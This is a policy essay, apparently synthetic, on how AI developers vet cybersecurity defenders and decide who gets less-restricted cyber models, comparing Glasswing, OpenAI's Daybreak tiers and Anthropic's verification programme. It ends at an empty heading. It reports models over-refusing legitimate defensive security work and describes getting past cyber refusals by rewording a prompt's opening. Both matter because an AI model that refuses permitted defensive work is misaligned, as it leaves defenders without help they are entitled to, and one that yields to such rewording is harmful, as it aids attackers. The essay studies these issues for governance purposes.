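# Who vets cyber defenders and who releases AI cyber capability to them: dividing the two decisions

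## Vetting a defender and releasing a capability: the two decisions

Several AI developers restrict the models most capable at cybersecurity work, or versions of those models with fewer safeguards, to people and organisations they believe to be defenders, meaning those who protect computer systems rather than break into them. This requires two decisions: whether an applicant is a legitimate and competent defender, and what access the applicant then gets. AI developers have mostly made both decisions themselves. In older fields, such as payment-card security and government clearances, different bodies make the two decisions.

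### The same request from a defender and an attacker

Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems so that they can fix the flaws the testers find. A tester might ask an AI model to scan a client's private code for common security flaws and write a working exploit for each, meaning code that uses the flaw to make the program do something it should not. This is ordinary work, since the exploit proves to the client that the flaw is real. A criminal with a stolen copy of the code would type the same request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly this example and rates it as a request for the main technical work of an attack. If the request also told the model to find targets on the internet and run the exploit against them, the model would be handling almost the whole operation.

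Milder requests have the same problem. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code", a request that could lead to a patch or a break-in. Dual-use cyber capability is the ability to do technical work like this, which serves both defence and attack.

Linder and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably infer a user's purpose from the wording of a prompt. They give two prompts that both ask a model to search a company's cloud storage for files that look like passwords, download them, and then clear the logs. Three leading models refused one prompt and carried out the other because the opening lines differed. An attacker could therefore get past the refusal by rewriting the opening.

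Asking users to declare their purpose works no better. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them or gave vague, unhelpful answers, which were identified by pattern matching. The rate was 21.8% when the student mentioned being authorised or on the defending team, against 11.6% without such a statement. When the same tasks were rerun with the statement removed, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The models date from 2024, so these rates are out of date, but the underlying problem remains. Attackers can easily type a false claim of authority, so a model that accepts such claims is easy to fool, but rejecting them means turning defenders away.

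Developers therefore look outside the conversation to establish who is asking. Helton describes this from a user's perspective in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. After Anthropic's safeguards blocked Helton's security work, Helton applied to the company's verification programme and was approved a few days later for dual-use work, though ransomware remained prohibited.

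The policy idea behind such programmes is differential access: defenders should get a powerful capability before attackers do, and on better terms. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes stricter approaches for more dangerous capabilities, ranging from wide promotion, through managed access, to denial for all but a few. Even the strictest approach gives some defenders access, because attackers may steal a model, build their own or use an open one slightly behind the best. A blanket refusal would leave defenders facing tools they had never been able to try, which the report calls an "offensive overhang". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) makes a similar case, describing a limited "defender's window". These arguments don't settle who should choose the defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* mostly advises developers,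 and envisages them choosing the defenders.

### Vetting and release

Whoever vets an applicant must check its identity, its competence, and its authority to test its targets. Authority is easy to overlook. A skilled and honest tester who attacks a system without the owner's consent is usually breaking the law. A certificate of skill does not show that the owner has consented, and consent can change with every client.

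The release authority decides which model the applicant gets, with which safeguards removed, for how many users, under what monitoring and for how long. It can also revoke access. The decision is seldom a plain yes or no. *Navigating Dual-Use*, from Irregular, the security company where most of Linder's co-authors work, lists several responses between allowing a request and refusing it, including allowing it under monitoring or after an identity check. The developer can also vary the form of the release. In August 2026 Anthropic made its Claude Mythos 5 model available inside a security product and announced that the model would soon reach partners' defence tools, so that a team could benefit from it without direct access (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

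The security team of a small water utility might pass vetting because its members are who they say they are, they know the plant, and their employer owns the systems they want to test. That does not mean they should get a model that writes exploits with few restrictions. *Asymmetry by Design* points out that water utilities, schools and hospitals are frequent targets and often lack even basic security tools, and a thief who stole one employee's login would have the model too. That report's sample scheme gives the fullest access to large software makers and security vendors, partly because their own defences make stolen credentials less likely. Smaller trusted organisations get a model that will write a demonstration exploit but will not plan a campaign against a named target. A sensible release authority might accept the utility team's vetting result and still give it only the narrower model,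 or refuse direct access and have a specialist firm run the tests.

The worry about stolen access has some basis. In April 2026, according to Bloomberg, a handful of people from a private online forum got into Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting flaws, on the day the company announced its limited release (relayed in Arab News, *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). One member of the group was a contractor to Anthropic or worked for one, and according to Fortune (2026) the group guessed the model's location from leaked knowledge of the company's past practices. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's environment. If the account is right, even a perfect list of approved organisations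 would not have kept the group out.

Security controls are hard to assign to either decision alone. A vetting body can check whether an applicant uses strong authentication and company-owned devices. But how much protection is enough depends on the model being offered, which the release authority knows more about.

### Wrong grants and wrong refusals

An access decision can be wrong because it gives access to someone who misuses it or cannot keep it secure, or because it denies access to a legitimate defender who could have used it safely.

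A wrong grant first harms the owners of the systems that the misuser attacks and the people who depend on those systems, none of whom had any part in the decision. The developer may lose its reputation and the vetting body some of its credibility, but these losses may be far smaller than the damage.

Wrongly refusing a defender harms both the defender and everyone who relies on the software it would have fixed. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) gives some idea of how large that harm is. It studies Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Mythos Preview, and compares those firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm per month, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly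 as before. The share that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, but only because disclosures rose while the number of exploited flaws stayed the same. The extra disclosures therefore do not seem to have helped attackers, but the lower share is weaker evidence that defenders got to flaws that attackers would otherwise have used.

A rule about geography and ownership excluded the Chinese and Russian firms; no one vetted them and turned them down. They also had other AI tools, so Mosk's estimate measures the advantage of one model over lesser ones. The independent researchers in his study are closer to refused defenders. They look for flaws in other companies' software and sell what they find through bug bounties, which pay for each valid report, and they had no access to Mythos. After Glasswing began, those who had previously worked only on the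 participating firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, while their reports on other companies' software rose to roughly 2.5 times the earlier level. Exclusion reduced what they found in the participating firms' code, but they stayed in the market and gave other vendors more attention, so the loss to security as a whole was smaller than any one researcher's loss might suggest.

Release decisions can affect whole countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes defenders cut off from frontier models by price, a lack of infrastructure or another state's export decision, while their adversaries use such models to attack. It adds that defenders who have access can later lose it.

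Wrongly granting access is also easier to see than wrongly refusing it. When a wrong grant comes to light, people can point to a victim and a date, and probably to a record of what the model did. When a refusal was wrong, a flaw went unfound, but the applicant can rarely show that the model would have found it in time. A decision-maker held responsible only for visible mistakes will therefore tend to refuse too often, unless it has something to gain from granting access.

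### What each party stands to gain

Releasing capability to defenders can win a developer customers and make its tools the ones defenders are used to. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services, which may well be both public-spirited and an attempt to buy a market. Cybernews' *Reddit cybersecurity pros fear Anthropic's AI plan could hollow out cyber* reports security professionals' fears that Anthropic's expanded programme would start with free tools, make defenders dependent on them and then raise prices. A Reddit thread is poor evidence of a company's motives, but the commercial incentive exists whatever the motives are.

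The same developer also fears being publicly linked to a serious attack. Whether revenue or fear of scandal matters more probably depends on the applicant. A bank brings a large contract, whereas an unknown freelancer brings little revenue and could cause just as much scandal. A developer would therefore likely be too generous to the bank and too strict with the freelancer. Glasswing's membership fits that pattern, but it could equally be explained by the fact that flaws in widely used software matter most.

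An outside assessor paid by the applicant wants the applicant back next year and would lose business if it became known for failing clients, so its errors should lean towards wrong grants. A professional body favours its members, so it can make both kinds of error. It may vouch too readily for people who hold its certificates and overlook a self-taught bug hunter with a better record.

Security agencies know things about attackers that no company knows, but they also have their own interest in who gets a capability. An agency may want it for its own operations, or want domestic suppliers to have it before foreign ones, and an agency that breaks into foreign networks may prefer some flaws to stay unfixed. A dispute in the spring of 2026 shows how such interests can influence access decisions. White House officials opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos to roughly 70 more organisations,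 according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. About 50 already had it, including the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service. The officials cited security, but one source also told the Journal that more users would take up computing capacity and could hamper the government's own use of the model, as Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* relays. Anthropic denied that there was a shortage, in a statement carried by Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Some of this evidence is anonymous, and the security concern may have been the real one. Still, a government that uses a scarce model and has a say over who else may use it has a reason to limit access, even when the applicants are sound.

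### Four ways to arrange the roles

In the simplest arrangement, one party makes both decisions. Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber broadly work this way, with the company judging the applicant and granting access.

The other three arrangements add a separate vetting body. That body may vouch for someone through a credential, which can be a certificate, listing, membership or clearance. One common kind of credential is based on accreditation, the formal recognition that an organisation is competent to do a defined kind of work.

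- With an advisory credential, the release authority treats the credential as evidence and remains free to refuse. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* accepts several testing accreditations from firms that want its tier for penetration testers, and warns that meeting the listed requirements "doesn’t guarantee approval".
- Under joint approval, the vetting body and the release authority must both say yes. Anthropic reviews applications for its highest tier together with the US government. If the government can block an applicant, that is joint approval; if it only gives advice, Anthropic still decides alone.
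- With a binding credential, anyone who holds the credential is entitled to access. The release authority can set the terms for holders as a class, but it no longer chooses among them.

These differences determine whose bias affects access. If a credential is binding, the vetting body's mistakes lead directly to wrong decisions about access. Under joint approval, either party can stop a wrong grant if it catches the mistake, but either can also cause a wrong refusal. The effect of an advisory credential depends on habit as much as on rules, because a credential that the release authority never questions is binding in practice.

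The argument for dividing the roles is that the assessor's and the developer's interests may conflict. An assessor with no share in the sale can turn down the developer's biggest prospective customer, and a developer can refuse the assessor's best client. Dividing the roles adds little if the assessor depends on the developer for business or if both rely on the same certificate.

The argument against dividing the decisions is that it can leave nobody accountable when something goes wrong. After an attack, the assessor can say that it vouched for the firm's identity and skill but never chose the model, and the developer can say that it relied on a qualified assessor. Both statements may be true, and the victim still has nobody to hold responsible. A developer that had made both decisions could not offer that defence. Dividing vetting from release could correct the parties' biases or could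 just let each party blame the other. Payment-card security, government clearances and web certificates have divided similar decisions for years, and have had failures from both uncorrected bias and blame-shifting.

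## One company making both decisions: Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

Dividing vetting from release is worthwhile only if it improves on what AI developers already do. Anthropic began by choosing a short list of organisations to receive a model that the public could not use. OpenAI began by letting individual users prove their identity and relaxing the safeguards for them on a model that other customers also had.

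### How Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Claude Mythos Preview, which they could use to scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which it expected to cover substantial use during the preview.

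Anthropic said it chose these organisations because their software was important. The announcement contained no test that a company could apply to itself, and it did not explain why one security vendor was included and its competitor was not. Open-source maintainers could apply for the model through an existing programme. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that other organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

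On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. The new group came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations, which the first group had mostly lacked. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company first worked with the US government for several weeks. US officials had opposed a smaller expansion that spring. The nearest the paper comes to a published criterion is that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

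That figure describes most of the chosen partners and is not an entry threshold. It also measures how much a partner's software matters, not whether the partner will keep the model safe. For safety, Anthropic made each new organisation meet security requirements before getting access, but the announcement did not list them. A water company left out in June could not have learned from the announcement whether it was too small, too insecure or never considered.

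Choosing participants by consequence is a sensible way to ration a scarce model, since a flaw in widely used software puts everyone who runs it at risk. But it favours organisations that are already large. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, note that the first cohort leaned heavily towards big US firms, while many hospitals, utilities and port authorities struggle to hire the security staff they need. The June expansion partly corrected this. Still, Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, and Glasswing had reached about 200, so most legitimate defenders had no access even though nobody had judged them unfit.

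In October Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move into its Cyber Verification Program, which takes applications.

### From an identity check to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, together with the model GPT-5.3-Codex. Automated monitors looked for signs of suspicious cyber activity, and ordinary security work could trigger them. Individuals could reduce this friction by passing an automated identity check. Researchers and teams who wanted a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme.

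In April OpenAI added higher tiers for users willing to give more proof that they worked in cyber defence. Users in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" and more automation, and said it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It planned to enrol thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but released GPT-5.4-Cyber first to a limited group of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers.

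Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had signed up. Eight are banks or asset managers, and five (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also Glasswing launch partners. This may reflect whose systems matter most, but it also suggests that the two developers could make correlated errors, so that a good but little-known firm overlooked by one has a poor chance with the other. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, to evaluate the model's capabilities and safeguards, but did not mention any role for them in choosing who got it.

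The tiers make a large practical difference. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how each tier responded to a request for a working exploit for a published flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. The same model wrote the exploit for a user with trusted access but refused to run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI was previewing with a smaller group, built a tool for attacking the live system and tried it out by breaking into a local test service.

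In August OpenAI reorganised the tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue offered general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offered specialised cyber models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model at the time, completed 1.5% of them with normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, but the gap is wide enough to leave little doubt that Red approval is the one that matters for this kind of work. A penetration tester probably needs Red, though Blue may suit someone who reviews code and responds to incidents.

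OpenAI made the tiers stricter with GPT-6 Astra, a later general model. It had delayed the model's release after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). By late November 2026, OpenAI was giving access as follows.

| Level of access | Who can apply | GPT-6 Astra | Specialised cyber models |
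|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Normal safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, businesses and governments | Normal safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | None |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Daybreak Red with a further approval | Businesses that have Red | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber |

OpenAI reviews each request and weighs the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It does not give the weight of each factor or a pass mark. The last factor is hard to reconcile with the objective criteria that OpenAI promised in April, because it requires more judgment than matching a face to a passport, which a machine can do. A vendor with thousands of customers will surely look better on this measure than a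 hospital that only wants to protect itself. OpenAI also says that a purchase or contract alone does not guarantee access. This is a useful rule against selling approvals, but OpenAI both applies the rule and makes the sale.

Once OpenAI approves an organisation, the organisation's own administrators choose which employees and projects get the relaxed safeguards, so OpenAI does not vet every user either. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also verifies the customer's security setup, including the network addresses that requests may come from.

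OpenAI has narrowed the access open to independent researchers. In August it offered both Daybreak tiers to approved individuals. By November individuals could apply only for Blue, although OpenAI said some might get Red as an exception. According to a TechCrunch report relayed in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, some researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models (which anyone can download and alter) with the guardrails removed. Excluding individuals from Red may keep it from some people who shouldn't have it, because a company usually has more to lose than a lone user and can supervise its staff. But it will also shut out some freelancers who should have access, since they can't get Red through the normal application regardless of their skill or conduct.

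### What an identity check proves

An individual applying for Daybreak Blue needs a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small physical device used to sign in, and must then verify their identity. OpenAI warns that completing these steps does not guarantee approval. It gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to meet the new account-security rules or lose access.

The identity check links the account to a real person. Even if that person is dishonest, a banned user cannot easily return under another name, and investigators have somebody to look for. The hardware key protects that link afterwards, because a thief who steals only a password cannot sign in. But neither measure shows that the person is good at security work or has honest intentions, and a criminal who has never been caught may well have a valid passport.

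They also leave open how to establish that a user's work is authorised. OpenAI wrote in May that wider access would require more confidence in who is using a model, what systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. An identity check helps only with the first of these. For the other two, OpenAI relies on monitoring, restrictions on approved uses and legal attestations, in which applicants formally vouch for their own conduct.

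Suppose a penetration tester's contract with a client ends on Friday. On Monday the tester still has the same passport and hardware key, and can still type the same request about the client's systems, but no longer has any right to attack them. Monitoring may show OpenAI which systems the tester is targeting, but not that the client has withdrawn consent. An independent vetting body that examined the tester only once a year would miss this too. Somebody would have to confirm the tester's authority for each job, perhaps by contacting the client, which would be expensive for short jobs.

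### Choosing among competitors and governments

Access to the best models has become a competitive advantage in cybersecurity, alongside talent, data and infrastructure, and two companies now decide who gets it. This is the complaint behind the word "kingmakers" in the Axios headline. Axios also points out that restricting access lets the companies sell dangerous capabilities while keeping them from attackers, at a time when both were considering going public.

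The effect on competition is clearest for firms that sell security products. Ordinary Daybreak approval covers internal work only, so a firm cannot use that access in products it sells. In June OpenAI opened a separate partner programme that lets participating vendors use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in their products and services, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported. OpenAI reviews expressions of interest and contacts the firms it considers a good fit. If two vendors are bidding for the same hospital contract and only one is in the programme, OpenAI has influenced which one wins.

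Both developers also sell security tools. Anthropic's Claude Security scans code and suggests fixes, and OpenAI markets Daybreak as a suite of security products. Each company therefore decides whether to give access to firms that may compete with it. Axios does not accuse either company of turning away a rival, but a vendor rejected without detailed reasons could not tell whether competition was the reason.

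Governments are in the same position as the vendors. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among the bodies with access to its cyber models. Ukraine's digital ministry also uses Daybreak. These choices are reasonable, but they are also political. An American company may think first of the infrastructure that Americans depend on, while people in a smaller country would give their own cyber agency high priority. That agency has to persuade a foreign company that has no duty to treat applicants equally.

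The two companies followed different rules for similar models. Uren (2026) points out in *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation* that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to all its customers with safeguards while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few, even though the UK AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.5 might be better at cyber tasks. If that finding is right, a defender's access that spring depended more on which company had built the model than on how dangerous the model was.

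Both companies have conceded part of the criticism. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might be the best home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing, and it has since brought the US government into reviews for its highest tier. OpenAI wrote in June that frontier defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". But OpenAI still makes its own access decisions, and neither company's announcements describe a way for defenders it refuses to appeal to an independent body.

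### What the developer can see and do

There is a good case for leaving both decisions with the developer. It can watch how people use the model, whereas an outside assessor sees only an applicant's paperwork and perhaps an interview. OpenAI has warned that its permissive models may come with limits on zero data retention, an arrangement under which it does not keep a customer's requests. Those limits would help preserve this advantage. The developer can also cut off an account as soon as something looks wrong, while an assessor can only withdraw its credential and wait for the developer to act.

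The speed of approval also matters, because OpenAI released four specialised cyber models between mid-April and early November 2026, the last of them announced in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. A committee that took six months to approve each release would have been deciding about models that OpenAI had already replaced.

These are strong arguments for keeping the developer as release authority but weaker ones for letting it do the vetting. A firm's identity and competence do not change whenever a new model comes out, so an outside body could vouch for them once and renew its judgement periodically. The exception is the usage record, which only the developer has. How an applicant behaved with a less capable model is some of the best evidence about whether to trust it with a better one. An outside body would need the developer to share that record, which customers might reasonably dislike.

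When one company makes both decisions, there is also no separate assessor to share the blame if it approves an attacker. This helps refused defenders less, because they can complain only to the company that refused them. OpenAI's terms make users responsible for staying within their approved scope, so the company can still blame the user after wrongly granting access.

A developer's power to cut off access is of little use if the developer does not know who has access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's environment and still had access about two weeks after the launch. David Lindner, Contrast Security's security chief, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and that each addition to the group made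 a leak more likely.

Somebody has to inspect the release authority and its contractors as well as the partners, because vetting partners does not secure custody of the model. When one company both vets partners and releases the model, it has to inspect itself and its contractors.

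## Outside credentials and a company's decision: Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

In Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, a firm that tests other companies' security can support its application with a listing or accreditation from a body unconnected with Anthropic. Anthropic then decides what access the firm gets. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic replaced the programme's original single level of access with three tiers, each with its own requirements for evidence and security.

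### The three tiers

Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malware and checking that a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit writing. It takes its name from red teams, groups that imitate attackers to test an organisation's defences. Specialized Access allows testing of systems whose failure could endanger lives or markets, such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that move money between banks. Anthropic's instructions for applicants, as they stood in early December, set these terms:

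| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target decision time | Two days | Two weeks, but demand is causing delays | None |
| Who reviews applications | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the US government |

The limits on users make a leak less likely than under Glasswing, when thousands of people may have had access. Anthropic enforces the limits. On its developer platform, every administrator counts towards an organisation's limit, and an organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

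The boundary between Defense and Red Team Access matters most. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated multi-stage cyber operations, five times each. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), the success rate without safeguards was 67.6%.

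The test is small, and Anthropic ran it. It also can't have included much that Anthropic still blocks at this tier, such as deploying ransomware. But for operations like the ones tested, Red Team Access is about as useful as having no safeguards, so it matters a lot what evidence Anthropic accepts before granting it.

### What the accepted credentials examine

A testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs one of these proofs, in its own name:

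- a listing as a CVE Numbering Authority;
- full membership of FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams;
- a recent CVE credit;
- accreditation for security testing, for example as a CREST or CHECK firm or a FedRAMP 3PAO.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw a number so that people know they are discussing the same one. A CVE Numbering Authority is an organisation that may assign those numbers, often for flaws in its own products. It needs a sound process for receiving and publishing reports, but it doesn't need to be able to break into systems. Many numbering authorities are software makers that mostly handle flaws other people found. Being listed as a numbering authority suggests that a firm is established and handles sensitive reports responsibly, but it is very little evidence of skill at penetration testing.

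A CVE credit comes closer to testing skill, because it shows that the firm found at least one real flaw and reported it. But the catalogue covers obscure programs as well as major browsers, and one honest report is weak evidence of how the finder behaves the rest of the time. AI is also making flaws much easier to find. Help Net Security reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. A firm with modest ability and ordinary AI tools can probably now earn a credit that would once have taken real expertise.

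FIRST connects teams that respond to computer attacks, so that a team in one country can quickly reach a trusted counterpart in another. Existing members vouch for newcomers, so membership is evidence of a good reputation among peers. Membership was not designed to test whether a team can attack systems competently, and a team can be excellent at responding to break-ins without ever having carried one out.

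The testing accreditations fit better. CREST is a not-for-profit body that accredits security-testing firms and examines individual testers. According to Synack (2026), a testing company accredited by CREST since 2019, firms renew their accreditation every year and undergo a full audit of their methods, data handling and technical operations every three years. CREST can also act against a firm that behaves badly after accreditation, through its complaints and disciplinary process.

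The UK's National Cyber Security Centre runs CHECK, which approves firms to test government systems and critical infrastructure. Its testers need recognised technical qualifications and a government security clearance, so the scheme covers both competence and background. In the US, FedRAMP approves cloud services for federal agencies, and third-party assessment organisations (3PAOs) inspect those services. Their work includes penetration testing, but much of it is comparing a cloud provider's controls with a government list. They are recognised mainly for their competence and independence as inspectors.

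Any one of these proofs meets the requirement, but they reflect very different amounts of outside scrutiny. A government scheme has examined the skills and backgrounds of a CHECK firm's testers, while perhaps nobody outside a firm with a CVE credit has examined more than a single bug report from it.

None of the proofs shows that a client has agreed to a particular test, either. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The list for testing firms doesn't include this confirmation, although their business is attacking other people's systems. The programme's rules restrict these firms to systems they are authorised to test, but Anthropic relies on the firms to follow that rule.

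### A small firm applies

Anthropic lets a smaller firm with none of the listed proofs qualify if it has all four of the following: a business registration at least one year old, public information about its testing services, at least two testers who hold certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

Kestrel Row, an invented company with six staff, has tested websites for local manufacturers for three years. It has never sought CREST accreditation because no client has asked for it. Two of its testers hold the OSCP, a certificate that the training company OffSec awards to people who pass a timed exam in breaking into practice machines.

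Kestrel Row's Team subscription allows only Defense Access, so the firm first has to open an Enterprise or developer account. Its director applies from her company email address, verifies her identity with a passport and gives the firm's registration number. She links to the certificate issuer's own pages, since Anthropic warns that a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough, and uploads a test report with the client's name blacked out. She must also attest that the firm has six security controls in place. One requires staff to work on devices the organisation controls, so before she signs, the firm buys a laptop for a tester who has been using his own.

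If Anthropic meets its target, the firm has Defense Access two days later, while the Red Team review continues. Because of the backlog, that review takes longer than the two weeks Anthropic aims for. When approval arrives, it covers only Kestrel Row's own systems. The firm wanted to test clients' systems, so it has to apply again for approval as a managed service, in which its own staff operate the model and the client receives only a finished report. The director describes how the service runs and names a company officer to sign for it. Anthropic aims to decide within about a week, and if Kestrel Row used the model for a client before then, Anthropic could remove the firm from the programme.

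The separate application for client work may annoy a firm that does only client work, but there is a reason for it. Anthropic argued in August that direct access to a model poses the greatest risk, because a malicious user can steer it, and that people who receive only a patch or a report pose much less. Kestrel Row's clients have no direct access to the model.

If Anthropic had turned Kestrel Row down, the firm could have reapplied after seven days with stronger evidence. Its chances of approval seem fair. The route for small firms requires more relevant evidence than the main one. Two certified testers and a recent client are better evidence that a firm can do penetration testing than a numbering-authority listing is, yet a larger firm with that listing doesn't have to show either.

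Freelancers have no equivalent route, because individuals can apply only for Defense Access. If two certified freelancers set up a company, they could apply a year later. They might be no more skilled than before, but they would have a business to lose if they misused the model.

### Evidence and promises

Anthropic can check some of Kestrel Row's evidence for itself, against a passport, a company register or a certificate issuer's directory. For the security controls it relies mostly on the applicant's word. Help Net Security reported that applicants must provide proof of their controls, but Anthropic's instructions ask them to attest to the controls. For Red Team Access these are:

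- phishing-resistant login, such as a hardware key that won't work on a fake sign-in page;
- replacement at least every seven days of API keys, the codes that let software use the model;
- accounts on the company's own email domain;
- devices that the organisation controls;
- limits on outgoing network connections;
- background checks.

Specialized Access adds single sign-on, through which staff reach all their systems with one company login, and malware protection on managed devices.

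Anthropic can enforce a few of these promises through its own software. For example, its developer platform will not activate a Red Team workspace until the administrator has turned off API keys. But Anthropic cannot use software to verify that Kestrel Row ran a background check on its newest tester. This is a weakness, because a dishonest employee at an honest firm can do a lot of harm, and the background check is the only control on the list that concerns the character of the people using the model.

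An outside credential can sometimes fill the gap. A CHECK tester's clearance involves a government inquiry into their background, and CREST's audits look at how a firm handles data. In-house red teams also have to support their applications with evidence about their employer's security, which can be a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 Type II report. Both require an outside auditor to examine how an organisation protects information. A testing firm whose only credential is a CVE credit provides no outside evidence about how it protects its accounts or whom it employs.

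A firm that protects its access from theft may still use the model carelessly. In an opinion piece for TechRadar, an engineer who contributes to AI security standards argues that a vendor's decision to admit a customer does not show that the customer can use the model safely. The engineer wants organisations to check, before connecting such a model to real systems, that they can cut it off quickly, that they keep logs it cannot alter, and that one named person has the authority to stop it. Anthropic's six controls for Red Team Access include none of these, although a firm could easily attest to them too.

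Anthropic makes up for some of this by monitoring approved users, and it requires them to let it retain their data for that purpose. But organisations already exempt from data retention for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme without retention, so Anthropic depends more on having vetted them well.

### How much the credential decides

These credentials are advisory, since Anthropic can refuse a firm that holds one. It may also narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

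In October Anthropic also listed considerations that go well beyond a testing accreditation: the laws where an organisation operates, the risk that someone could compel it to give up its access, and the risk that the capabilities could end up elsewhere. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A CHECK firm that works mostly for the UK's defence ministry could therefore face extra caution even if its staff were some of the most thoroughly vetted of any applicant.

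Accepting outside credentials has advantages. CREST is better placed than an AI company to judge a firm's testing methods, and its audits spare Anthropic from repeating that work for every applicant.

The published list, which Glasswing lacked, also makes favouritism harder. A testing firm now knows what to prepare, and if Anthropic refused it after approving a competitor with the same accreditation, the firm would have a specific complaint. But the remaining factors are so broad that Anthropic could still apply them leniently to a large customer and strictly to a small one.

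Anthropic's discretion might also weaken in practice, because staff with a queue of Red Team applications could save a lot of time by approving anyone with a listed proof. The share of credentialled applicants that Anthropic refuses would show whether this was happening, but its guidance doesn't include that figure.

### Specialized Access and the US government

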